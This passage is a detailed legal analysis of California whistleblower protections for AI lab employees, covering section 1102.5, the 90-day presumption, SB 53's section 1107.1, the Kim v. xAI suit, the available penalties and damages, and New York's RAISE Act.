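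A federal trial judge applied the *McDonnell Douglas* test and threw out Lawson's whistleblower claim because he could not show that his employer's stated reason, poor performance, was a pretext. The federal appeals court thought the outcome depended on the choice of test, so it asked California's Supreme Court which one applied, and that court chose the test in section 1102.6.

The two tests can give different results when an employer has more than one motive. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the court looks for the single true reason, so an employee with bad sales figures will probably lose even if his manager also resented the complaints. Under section 1102.6, he can concede that the figures were bad and still show that the complaints contributed to the employer's decision. PPG argued that the older test should at least decide which cases reach trial. Kruger rejected this because employees would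 have had to prove that retaliation was in effect the only factor before they could try to prove that it was one of several.

PPG also warned that too many weak claims would go to trial. That worry is reasonable, but employers can still win before trial if their evidence is strong enough. A few months after *Lawson*, a California appeals court upheld a pretrial ruling for the employer in *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento*. The *Lawson* decision gave Lawson himself another chance to prove his claim, which the federal appeals court sent back to the trial court, according to the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*.

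Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), an employment-law guide from a firm that defends companies, describes section 1102.5 claims as harder to defend against since *Lawson*. The guide slightly understates the employee's burden when it suggests that she need only produce evidence that her whistleblowing was a contributing factor. She must persuade the judge or jury that it more likely than not was one.

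In *Lawson*, the court accepted that an employee must prove "retaliatory intent". Two years later, in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the nearly identical test in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires no such proof, and that it is enough if the report contributed to the decision. This difference could matter under both laws, though it may be narrow in practice because a California employee does not have to show that her manager was hostile to her. A lab could still use *Lawson* to argue that it moved a researcher off a project for her own good after a stressful complaint, not to punish her. No court is known to have decided whether section 1107.1 follows *Lawson* or *Murray* on intent. The wording of SB 53 comes from the California statute, which supports following *Lawson*.

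### Dismissal within 90 days of a report

Timing is often an employee's best evidence, and section 98.6 of the California Labor Code has given it more weight since 2024. Under the section's text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employer that takes prohibited action within 90 days of protected activity faces a "rebuttable presumption in favor of the employee's claim". The court assumes that the activity caused the punishment unless the employer offers evidence otherwise.

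The presumption applies to reports under the general law. Section 98.6 protects conduct described in the Labor Code chapter that contains section 1102.5 (Chapter 5, beginning with section 1101). LCW, a California law firm, also reads section 98.6 as covering some whistleblowing under section 1102.5.

It is much less clear whether the presumption covers reports that only section 1107.1 protects. SB 53 put its whistleblower rules in a new Chapter 5.1 (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*), which section 98.6 does not name. But section 98.6 also forbids retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded" to an employee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), an analysis of the bill that created the presumption, courts take this phrase to mean rights under the Labor Code. Section 1107.1 is in the Labor Code, so a researcher who reports a danger that breaks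 no law has a reasonable argument that the presumption covers her. The lab would reply that the Legislature could have added Chapter 5.1 to section 98.6 and did not. A researcher who reports a breach of SB 53 can avoid the dispute by relying on section 1102.5.

The presumption also helps the employee only until the employer offers evidence of a legitimate reason. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that she would need to show only that the employer knew of her protected activity and then acted against her within the 90 days. Once the employer offers its evidence, she has to show that the reason is a pretext, much as under *McDonnell Douglas*. A dismissed employee is therefore better off bringing claims under both sections, using section 98.6 for its presumption and section 1102.5 for its heavier burden on the employer. The committee's analysis states that section 1102.5 already had a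 90-day presumption, but the California Department of Industrial Relations lists one under section 98.6 and none under section 1102.5.

The bill's author told the committee that the Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation claims, largely because workers could not obtain evidence of motive. That figure includes many kinds of complaints, such as wage disputes, and some of them must have been weak. Business groups answered that judges already consider timing, and that in some cases three months is too long to suggest a connection.

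The 90-day presumption may help safety staff more than most employees. Someone who reports a possible breach every month is always within 90 days of her last report, whereas an accountant who reports once loses the presumption if the company waits until day 91 to act. If the lab replied that it had tolerated the safety employee's earlier reports, she would want to show how the last one differed, for example that it embarrassed someone more senior.

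### Temporary injunctions

A retaliation case can take years, and by then the model that worried the employee may be out of date. Section 1107.1(h) lets her ask a court for a temporary order while the case runs. The court "shall" grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. This is easier to meet than California's usual test for such orders, which weighs her chance of winning against the harm to each side. But the section also lets the court do what it considers "just and proper", so the judge still has considerable discretion.

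When deciding whether to grant a fired worker urgent help, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, meaning the likelihood that the dismissal will frighten them into silence. This gives her an answer to the argument an employer can ordinarily make, that urgent help is unnecessary because money can make up for lost pay later. Paying her two years later does not help colleagues who have stopped writing honest memos in the meantime. This could be her strongest argument on a small safety team, where everyone knows who left and why.

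These rules in SB 53 are very similar to ones the Legislature added to the general law in 2017, in sections 1102.61 and 1102.62, including the duty to consider the chilling effect on colleagues. Both laws also keep an order in force during an appeal, whereas in California an appeal normally suspends an order that compels someone to act, such as an order to take an employee back.

It is harder to predict what a judge would order against a frontier developer. The lab might argue that giving a dismissed employee access to model weights is a security risk. A judge could then order the lab to keep paying her, or to let her shares continue to vest, without restoring that access. The order cannot stop the lab from disciplining her for conduct unrelated to her claim. If she has agreed to arbitration, she can still ask a court for temporary relief, but California's arbitration statute requires her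 to show that a later award might be ineffectual without that relief.

### *Kim v. X.AI Corp.*

Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX, case 26CV495445 in Santa Clara County Superior Court, will test the general law on something close to a safety researcher's facts. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed on 9 June, makes five claims:

1. retaliation under section 1102.5(b);
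2. retaliation under section 98.6(a);
3. wrongful discharge in violation of public policy;
4. unfair competition, under the Business and Professions Code;
5. breach of the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a promise that the law implies in every contract.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024 and led its research tools from that December. He alleges that he repeatedly warned Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised him, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that xAI was neglecting safety and that its chatbot, Grok, might help people make bombs or biological weapons. According to the complaint, Ba once replied that "AI safety is useless". In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, Kim moved full-time to the safety team. In August he sent the legal department a report that Grok discriminated between racial groups.

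On Friday 12 September he briefed Elon Musk on the project, and he and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work the following week. Ba fired him on the Monday, telling him the project was "not working out".

Most of the people Kim told seem to qualify as recipients under section 1102.5. Musk and Ba had authority over him, and the head of legal could presumably investigate. Hendrycks may not qualify, because the section refers to another employee and an outside adviser may not be one. The harder question is whether Kim had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation of law. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cites several laws, and xAI has a possible reply to each.

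| Law cited | What troubled Kim | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law on sharing weapons information | Grok might explain how to make bombs or bioweapons | The law requires knowledge that the recipient plans a violent crime |
| State policy on AI, Government Code section 11549.63 | Grok treated racial groups differently | The quoted passage describes what "should" happen and sets no clear duty |
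| Consumer Legal Remedies Act | xAI presented Grok as safe and unbiased | The complaint describes this as Kim's belief, not as something he told a manager |
| Unfair Competition Law | The same conduct, and misinformation from Grok | It is a broad law, and Kim must show what was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent |

The consumer-protection theory looks the most promising because a false claim about a product already on sale is a present violation. Kim must have disclosed facts pointing to such a claim, and his report on racial bias arguably did so if xAI was advertising a neutral chatbot. His warnings about weapons are weaker under section 1102.5 because he describes practices that "virtually guaranteed" future unlawful acts, whereas the violation in *Killgore*, the case about the unfinished Army assessment, was already in preparation.

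Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that European rules required. This is probably the most clearly unlawful act in the complaint, but it adds little support to his main claim because section 1102.5 does not cover European law and Kim does not describe reporting the episode to anyone.

Kim's evidence of motive is much stronger. Ba had received the bias report, had scorned safety work, and acted one working day after Kim briefed Musk. Kim further alleges that Ba made accusations and withdrew them during the dismissal meeting, and that Hendrycks told him that night that Ba kept changing the reason for the dismissal. Changing explanations are classic evidence of a hidden motive. Hendrycks could testify about that conversation, although xAI would surely point out that Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded.

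If a jury accepted that the reports contributed, xAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired Kim anyway. "Not working out" is a weak reason without supporting documents, especially as xAI had promoted him nine months earlier. The company's best point may be that Ba had heard similar complaints since December 2024 and kept Kim on. Kim would have had to prove that the stated reason was false under *McDonnell Douglas*, but under *Lawson* he can concede that Ba thought the project was failing and still argue that the reports influenced the decision.

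The contributing-factor test also helps Kim reconcile his retaliation claim with his contract claim, which alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. A court looking for a single reason might conclude that xAI fired him over money, not safety. Under section 1102.6, both motives can have contributed, and a wish to avoid paying an employee what he was about to earn would hardly count as a legitimate reason for firing him.

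The 90-day presumption also fits, because Kim's reports in July, August and September 2025 all fall within 90 days of his dismissal, though his earlier ones do not. The count under section 98.6 does not mention the presumption. The Government Code passage may help Kim more with his public policy claim than with his section 1102.5 claim, because the *Tameny* exception depends on a policy set out in a statute. xAI could still object that the policy is too general to govern how a private company treats its staff.

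xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters's requests for comment on the suit, in the report that Claims Journal carried. No answer from the companies and no ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026, so Kim's account remains one side of the story.

### If xAI had fired Kim in 2026

If the same events had happened a year later, Kim could have added a claim under section 1107.1. His work on the safety team included collecting data on catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, which should make him a covered employee from July onwards. It is less clear whether he would have been covered while he was running research tools, although he was already giving warnings then.

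The main change would be to what counts as a protected report. Kim would no longer need to point to a law against helping users make anthrax, but he would need reasonable cause to believe that Grok posed a specific and substantial danger on the scale that SB 53 requires. The complaint offers little support for this. It describes his concern that Grok could give usable guidance and his proposal for stronger tests, but no result showing that Grok had given such guidance. In a 2026 claim, a spreadsheet of Grok's answers to questions about pathogens might be stronger evidence than anything in the present complaint.

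Kim's report on racial bias would still fall under the general law, because bias is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. That could make motive harder to prove. The bias project was the work closest to the dismissal, so xAI might argue that any anger was about bias and that the weapons warnings played no part. That defence would be awkward, because xAI would come close to admitting that the bias report contributed to the dismissal, and Kim could rely on section 1102.5 for that report. He might also have a simpler claim under both laws if xAI had published a safety framework promising tests that Ba had refused to run.

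The burdens of proof would be the same, and so would the chance of a temporary injunction, which Kim could have sought under the general law in September 2025. His complaint does not ask for one, and he would have little use for it because he has a new job. But the complaint alleges that most of the safety team left xAI after his dismissal. If colleagues testified that they had left, or had stopped raising concerns, because of what happened to him, a judge deciding on an injunction would have to consider that.

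No lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public. The section has been in force for only eleven months and protects people at a handful of companies, and any disputes may be going to private arbitration. Employees can also wait before suing. Even complaints to the Labor Commissioner can generally be filed up to one year after the retaliation, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations.

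### The dismissal of an OpenAI executive

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with verified adults. According to TechSpot, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, and the firing was unrelated to any issues she might have raised. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, adds that she had been on leave beforehand. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false" in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar.

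On these facts, she might have no whistleblower claim even if her opposition was the real reason. Offering erotic chat to adults is generally lawful and poses no catastrophic risk. She would need to have reported something more, such as a reasonable belief that the age checks would fail and expose children to material the law forbids.

If she had reported that, each side would have a plausible account of the dismissal. She could point to the short time between Sam Altman's announcement of the feature in October 2025 and her dismissal in January. OpenAI could point to the colleague's accusation. Both accounts could be true, because a company may investigate a genuine complaint more eagerly when it concerns an employee who has become a nuisance.

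Under the contributing-factor test, Beiermeister could win in that situation, but she would need evidence that outsiders do not have about when the colleague complained, who decided to act on the complaint, whether those people knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had handled similar accusations against staff who had not objected to anything. Proof that she never discriminated against anyone would help but might not be enough. If OpenAI honestly believed the accusation after a fair investigation, and had fired others on similar findings, it could still show that it would have fired her regardless of her objections.

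## What a lab pays for retaliation

If OpenAI could not prove that defence, the employee could receive a penalty, damages or a court order. A penalty punishes the company and has a fixed ceiling. Damages compensate the employee for what she lost and, in bad cases, include an extra sum to punish the employer. A court order makes the company do something, such as give her the job back. Writers on SB 53 have sometimes treated these as the same, although the amounts differ greatly.

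### The $10,000 penalty

Under section 1102.5(f) of the California Labor Code, an employer that retaliates owes a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the money goes to the employee. When setting the amount, the Labor Commissioner must consider the type of violation, the economic or mental harm, and the chilling effect on the workplace. A lab that demotes an engineer in March and fires her in June has arguably committed two violations, which would raise the maximum to $20,000.

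The penalty took this form only recently. Littler's *2003 California Legislative Update*, a law firm's guide for employers, lists the penalty among that year's changes. It applied only to corporations and limited liability companies in the California Labor Code's *Sections 1101-1106* (2005), and a digest by the California Legislature (2013) describes the same limit. The money went to the state until the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) redirected it to the employee and extended the penalty to all employers from 1 January 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023), the bill's sponsors worried that employers could avoid the penalty by organising as limited liability partnerships. The ceiling has stayed at $10,000 since 2004, while consumer prices have risen by more than 70%.

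Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, or nearly $1,600 a second. At that rate, OpenAI takes in the maximum penalty of $10,000 in about six seconds. A company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in that amount in under 11 minutes. The Institute for Law & AI reasonably calls the penalty "meagre".

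### SB 53's $1 million penalty

SB 53 also has a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and commentators differ on whether it applies to retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's note for employers, lists it among the consequences of non-compliance, right after the whistleblower rules. The Institute for Law & AI treats $1 million as the cap for other violations of SB 53 and gives $10,000 as the figure for retaliation.

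The wording of the act settles this point against Greenberg Traurig's presentation. As the California Legislature enacted it, section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code applies to a large frontier developer that does one of four things:

1. "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" that Chapter 25.1 requires;
2. "makes a statement in violation of subdivision (e)", which bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk;
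3. "fails to report an incident";
4. "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

Retaliation is not on the list, and the rules against it are in the Labor Code. The penalty depends on the severity of the breach, and the state can recover it only "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". An employee therefore cannot sue for it, and the act gives her no share. The penalty also does not apply to a lab that fails to set up the anonymous reporting channel or tell covered employees their rights, because those duties are in the Labor Code too. Greenberg Traurig's sentence accurately describes SB 53 as a whole, but a manager who read it as the penalty for firing a whistleblower would overestimate that penalty a hundredfold.

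Retaliation could still cost a lab up to $1 million indirectly if its published framework promised not to punish staff who report safety problems, because firing someone for a report would then breach the framework. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's internal governance practices but does not require that promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out. Even without that promise, the Attorney General could act on the breach that the employee reported. If she revealed that the lab lied about failed tests, the state could seek up to $1 million for the lie but nothing under this section for her dismissal.

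### Penalties for punishing a warning about a lawful danger

Even the $10,000 penalty is doubtful when a covered employee has warned of a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5(f) penalises each violation of "this section", but a lab that fires her for that warning has violated section 1107.1 instead. FindLaw's text of section 1107.1 contains no penalty, and its clause on cumulative remedies only preserves penalties available under other laws.

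The Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53 as applying the existing Labor Code remedies to the new provisions. That is accurate for the burden of proof and injunctions, which the Legislature restated in section 1107.1. But the Legislature did not restate the penalty, and a lab would argue that it omitted the penalty on purpose. The Institute's low figure may therefore be too high for these cases.

Section 98.6, the source of the 90-day presumption, has its own $10,000 penalty, also payable to the employee. The lab owes her this penalty if the section's ban on retaliation for exercising "any rights" covers warnings under section 1107.1. She would make the same argument to get the presumption.

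Section 98.6 also entitles some employees to reinstatement and lost wages, but these are harder for her to claim. In the text of Senate Bill No. 497, the sentence granting those remedies lists several kinds of protected conduct but does not repeat the phrase about "any rights". She could argue that the list includes conduct "delineated in this chapter", and that section 98.6, which is part of the chapter, mentions the exercise of rights. That argument is reasonable but untested. She can at least file a complaint under section 98.6, because the California Department of Industrial Relations includes it among the laws that the Labor Commissioner enforces.

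### Damages under the general law

Section 1102.5 does not list the damages an employee can recover, so the courts have had to work them out, with some help from the California Labor Code's *Section 1105* (2023). That section has provided since 1937 that nothing in the same chapter prevents an injured employee from recovering damages. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S., Inc.* (2015), a dentist fired a dental hygienist after she told the police that a co-worker might have stolen her wedding ring. A jury awarded her $117,768 for past economic losses, and the appeals court upheld the award. The court described section 1102.5 as giving "a right of action for damages", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California Court Approves Retaliation Protection For Private Police Report*.

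Damages can include compensation for emotional distress as well as lost pay. An appeals court held in *Mathews v. Happy Valley Conference Center* (2019) that punitive damages are also available. Jeremiah Mathews, a cook and maintenance supervisor, reported that a director had sent sexual text messages to male staff, and his employer fired him within a month. The court noted that the statutory penalty is "in addition to" other remedies, and that section 1102.5 lacks the kind of detailed remedial scheme that might exclude punitive damages. *Recent Employment Law Decisions*, by CELA, an association of employees' lawyers, suggests that this may have been the first explicit holding on this point. According to Midpage's *Mathews v. Happy Valley Conference*, the court also considered the combined net worth of the conference centre and its parent church when it upheld the size of the award. A court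 could therefore consider an AI lab's wealth when reviewing an award against it.

Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A corporation owes them only if an officer, director or managing agent committed or approved the wrongdoing. An engineer would find this easier to show if a co-founder fired her in anger than if her team leader quietly left her off a list of people to keep.

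Legal fees can exceed the damages. Proskauer's *Mathews v. Happy Valley Conference Ctr* (2020) reports a jury award of $900,000 and fees of almost $1 million. Mathews obtained those fees through a federal discrimination claim because section 1102.5 did not yet provide for them. The Legislature added fees in 2020, as Seyfarth Shaw notes. Proskauer's *Slone v. El Centro Reg'l Med. Ctr* (2025) mentions *Winston v. County of Los Angeles* (2024), in which an appeals court applied the change to a case that was already under way. The section lets a court make the lab pay a successful employee's legal fees, but gives it no power to make an unsuccessful employee pay the lab's.

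An employee who proves that her report contributed to her dismissal can still be denied attorney's fees if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, as happened in *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *Court of Appeals Decision May Offer Employers Relief for Attorneys' Fees* (2025) contrasts this with California's discrimination statute, under which such an employee may recover fees. Section 1107.1(f) also limits fees to a plaintiff who brings "a successful action", so *Lampkin* will probably apply there too. A researcher with a real record of missed deadlines has to consider that risk before she hires a lawyer.

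### Damages under section 1107.1

Section 1107.1 provides for legal fees and injunctions but does not mention damages. Luskin noticed the gap within weeks of the signing and predicted litigation over it. Greenberg Traurig and the Institute for Law & AI both state that employees can claim damages, but neither cites wording in the section that allows them.

A lab would rely on the new right–exclusive remedy doctrine. When a statute creates a right that did not exist at common law, the remedy in the statute is normally the only one, unless it is inadequate. The law firm Payne & Fears (2014) describes an appeal in which the court used this doctrine to throw out $195,000 in punitive damages for violations of the rules on pay stubs and minimum wages. The right to warn the state about a danger that breaks no law is new. The Legislature also provides for damages expressly when it wants them. California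 Government Code section 12653, which protects people who report fraud against the government, lists reinstatement, double back pay, interest, special damages and punitive damages. Labor Code section 1105, which preserves damages under the general law, covers only its own chapter, and SB 53 put the dedicated provisions in a new one.

The employee has the better argument, at least for ordinary compensation. The doctrine makes an exception for inadequate remedies, and neither a temporary order nor attorney's fees would replace a year's lost salary. Section 1102.5 does not list damages either, yet by 2025 the courts had allowed compensatory and punitive damages under it. The Legislature then borrowed much of section 1102.5's language for section 1107.1 and told courts to construe SB 53 liberally. It probably did not mean to give people who warn of mass casualties weaker remedies than a hygienist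 who reported a missing ring.

Punitive damages are less certain. In the pay-stub case, the court relied partly on the wage statutes already containing penalties meant to punish. Section 1107.1 has no such penalties, which helps the employee, but a court reluctant to go beyond the text might allow only compensation.

This dispute matters less for an employee whom the lab has dismissed, because she can bring a common-law claim for wrongful discharge. In *Boston v. Penny Lane Centers* (2009), an employee complained that her workplace was unsafe after clients fought during her group therapy session and injured her. The company fired her a month later. She based her claim on the policy behind the Labor Code's safety rules, and a jury awarded her $500,000 in compensation and $200,000 in punitive damages. Proskauer's *Boston v. Penny Lane Centers, Inc* (2009) reports that the appeals court upheld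 the award and rejected the employer's argument that another statute gave her an exclusive remedy. A covered employee could likewise argue that her dismissal violated the public policy in section 1107.1.

SB 53 preserves common-law claims through a clause near its end, under which the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Luskin doubted whether the separate cumulative-remedies clause preserves them. California courts have recognised a common-law claim for retaliatory dismissal since 1980, but it covers only workers who are fired or forced to resign by intolerable conditions. A researcher whom the lab demotes, or moves to a project with no safety work, would have to rely on section 1107.1. The common-law claim also does not let the employee recover legal fees, so a dismissed employee would be wise to plead both that claim and section 1107.1.

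### Private penalty suits and criminal liability

The Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf when an employer breaks the Labor Code. If the provision violated has no penalty, the act supplies one, usually $100 per employee for each pay period. Since a 2024 reform, the state has taken 65% of the penalties and the affected employees 35%, so one dismissed engineer would receive almost nothing.

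California's Private Attorneys General Act could matter more if a large developer never created the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires. At $100 per employee per pay period, a year's violation at a company with 200 covered employees and 26 pay periods would lead to a penalty of $520,000, of which each employee would receive $910. A court could reduce the total sharply if the company had taken reasonable steps to comply. The act does not allow suits over missing notices or posters, so employees probably couldn't use it to sue a company for failing to tell them their rights. Nobody is known to have used the act to enforce SB 53.

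Retaliation is also a crime under the general law. Under Section 1103 of the California Labor Code, an individual who violates the chapter faces up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and a corporation faces a fine of up to $5,000. In 2005 the section applied only to an "employer", but it now also applies to "any other person or entity", which could include the manager who decided to retaliate. Prosecutions appear to be rare.

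Section 1103, the criminal provision, covers only violations of its own chapter, as does section 1105. A manager who fires an engineer for revealing that the lab filed an incident report late may therefore be committing a misdemeanour. But if the lab has broken no law, section 1103 does not apply, even when he fires her for warning that a model could help kill thousands of people.

### An engineer with $2 million in unvested shares

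An invented example shows how these remedies add up. An engineer earns $400,000 a year and has $2 million in shares that will vest in equal parts over four years. Her lab fires her for making a protected report, and after a year of looking for work she finds a job at the same salary. By then she has lost $400,000 in pay and $500,000 in shares.

The other $1.5 million depends on her new job. If the new employer grants her comparable shares, she has lost nothing more. If it grants none, she can claim the $1.5 million as well, but she must persuade the court that she would have stayed long enough to receive it. The table leaves out legal fees, emotional distress, interest and punitive damages.

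| Basis of the claim | New job brings comparable shares | New job brings no shares |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5, with one full penalty | $910,000 | $2.41 million |
| Section 1107.1 alone, if it allows damages | $900,000 | $2.4 million |
| Section 1107.1 alone, if it does not | $0 | $0 |
| Double back pay, counting salary only | $1.3 million | $2.8 million |
| Double back pay, counting salary and that year's shares | $1.8 million | $3.3 million |

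California grants double back pay to people who report fraud against the government, and a federal bill would extend it to AI whistleblowers. Doubling this engineer's back pay would add between $400,000 and $900,000, depending on whether a court counted shares as pay. The penalty in the first row is at most about 1% of what she recovers.

Most of the money at stake is in the shares, which are also the hardest part to value. If the lab is privately held, she cannot look up a market price, though the lab's recent sales of stock to investors would be good evidence. If the lab's valuation doubled between her dismissal and the trial, the two sides would argue over which date to use. The lab could also argue that people in its industry change jobs often and that she would have left within four years anyway.

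A court order could be worth more to her than any penalty. If a judge made the lab resume her salary and vesting after two months, her loss would fall from $900,000 to $150,000. A court may also grant a permanent injunction under section 1107.1, although Luskin observes that the section does not describe what permanent relief should contain. Reinstatement is the obvious candidate. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice to university staff, lists it among the possible consequences of violating section 1102.5. If the court refused damages under section 1107.1 but reinstated her after a year, she could still earn the remaining $1.5 million in shares. She would not recover the $900,000 already lost unless she also won on the common-law claim.

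### Whether lawsuits deter a large lab

The Institute for Law & AI accepts that a lawsuit for damages might deter a company that a $10,000 fine would not. Some California verdicts support this. In *Zirpel v. Alki David Productions* (2023), a whistleblower who had raised safety concerns won about $7 million, including $6 million in punitive damages. But Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Employee Wins $7M on Claims That He Was Fired* describes unusually bad conduct, including a boss who screamed obscenities at the whistleblower in front of colleagues and used a slur to reveal his sexual orientation. A jury is unlikely to see that kind of evidence against a lab with a competent human-resources department.

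Appeals courts also cut large awards. In *Briley v. City of West Covina* (2021), which Proskauer summarises, a jury gave a fired city employee more than $500,000 in lost wages and $3.5 million for emotional distress. The appeals court found the distress award excessive and ordered a new trial on it unless he accepted $1.1 million instead. Smaller verdicts are common too. Manuel Contreras, the forklift driver who misread the Equal Pay Act, won just over $172,000, according to HRD's *California court expands whistleblower shield when workers misread pay laws*.

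The $7 million in *Zirpel* equals about an hour and a quarter of OpenAI's revenue. Punitive damages can take a defendant's wealth into account, but the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should seldom reach ten times the compensation. If the engineer in the example won $2.4 million in compensation and nine times that in punitive damages, the total would be $24 million, or roughly four hours of OpenAI's revenue. The same award would be almost 5% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, so lawsuits may deter smaller labs reasonably well.

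Publicity probably matters more than money to the largest companies. A lawsuit can force executives to testify under oath and hand over their messages, and a complaint can harm the company before a court rules. Devin Kim's complaint put the alleged remark that "AI safety is useless" in the news on the day his lawyers released it. In 2024 OpenAI gave up its exit agreements soon after journalists exposed them, without any fine or judgment. The company depends on a small number of researchers who can easily work elsewhere, so it had reason to worry about what they thought.

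However, a lab can keep many disputes out of public view through arbitration, and it can offer a settlement that requires both sides to keep the terms confidential. Employees may accept because litigation is slow. Green Thumb fired Contreras in September 2020, and the appeals court restored his full verdict in December 2025. In a case that long, the AI model that worried an engineer would be several generations out of date by the end.

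Damages also depend on how much the employee lost, not on how serious her warning was. AI engineers are in demand, and many would find new work quickly. If the engineer in the example took a job with the same pay and shares after one month, her economic loss would be about $75,000. The lab would owe her a twelfth of what it would owe if she had spent a year out of work, even though it had silenced the same warning and frightened the same colleagues. A penalty based on revenue would avoid this problem because it would not depend on how soon she found another job. At 0.01% of annual revenue, OpenAI would owe $5 million for firing her, and a developer at the $500 million threshold would owe $50,000.

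## How New York, Illinois and the European Union chose

New York relies on its general retaliation law because the Legislature dropped the whistleblower section from its AI safety bill. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, capped the penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per employee for each violation, as in California, regardless of the developer's size. Larger developers would have faced larger penalties for breaching the bill's safety rules, since the Attorney General could seek up to 5% of the cost of the computing used to train a company's frontier models for a first breach. Illinois has both a general law and dedicated provisions, while the European Union has one directive that covers AI alongside many other fields.

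### The section New York deleted

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act on 27 March 2025. Section 1422 of his bill barred large developers from retaliating against an employee who told the company or the Attorney General about an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the risk existed, and the protection applied whether or not the company had complied with the law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model that committed a crime with little human intervention.

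New York's bill defined employees broadly to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical harm. SB 53 uses nearly the same words, but to limit protection to certain insiders.

Legislators cut this section before both houses passed the bill in June 2025. The passed version, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no employee section. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), written the week after the vote, lists the whistleblower rules among the parts that had just been cut. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, instead reports that the act Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 contained the section and that the amendments of 27 March 2026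 removed it. Cooley seems to have worked partly from the March 2025 bill, because it also lists an annual audit among the signed act's requirements, and legislators had cut that audit at the same time as the section.

Hochul did not remove the whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection, in her signing memorandum, that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her amendments copied much of California's SB 53 into New York law but left out its whistleblower rules. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists that omission among the notable differences between the two states' acts.

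Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the lower house, gave the reason on record for the original cut. According to MultiState, his office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the section. The table tests that belief against section 740, the general statute he had in mind.

| | Deleted section 1422 | Section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
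| Recipients | The developer or the Attorney General | A supervisor or any public body |
| Outsiders | Contractors, including firms, and unpaid advisers who do safety work | Individual contractors who are not employers themselves |
| Telling the employer first | Not required | Usually required before going to a public body |
| What the employee can seek | A temporary court order, plus a penalty if the Attorney General sues | Lost pay, the job back, legal fees, a penalty and sometimes punitive damages |

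Bores was largely right. Section 740 is the better law for an ordinary employee, since she can sue for her own losses and does not have to estimate whether 100 people are in danger. But the cut left some people without protection. Section 740 covers only those who work for "wages or other remuneration", which excludes an unpaid member of a safety advisory board. It also forbids only retaliation, while section 1422 would have forbidden a developer to prevent a report, as a secrecy clause might.

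### Section 740 of the New York Labor Law

Section 740 was weak until recently. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), New York's highest court held that a worker who reasonably believed the employer had broken a law had no claim unless it actually had. The violation also had to endanger the public. The Legislature rewrote the section in 2021, and the new version took effect on 26 January 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*.

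The current text of section 740, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who discloses, or threatens to disclose, an employer's activity, policy or practice. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct either violates a law, rule or regulation or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", so a warning about a lawful danger can be protected. The wording is close to SB 53's, but New York does not also require a catastrophic risk. Section 740 would therefore cover a warning that a model could kill everyone in a small office.

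The section covers current and former employees, as well as "natural persons employed as independent contractors" who carry out work for the business and are not themselves employers. It protects them whether or not reporting is part of their job. It also protects those who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it, which would help a researcher told to switch off a safeguard that no law requires.

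New York protects reports to supervisors, regulators, police, courts, and any member of Congress or a state legislature, among others. A researcher there can therefore write to a single senator, while California may not protect a researcher who does the same. Neither state protects disclosures to the press.

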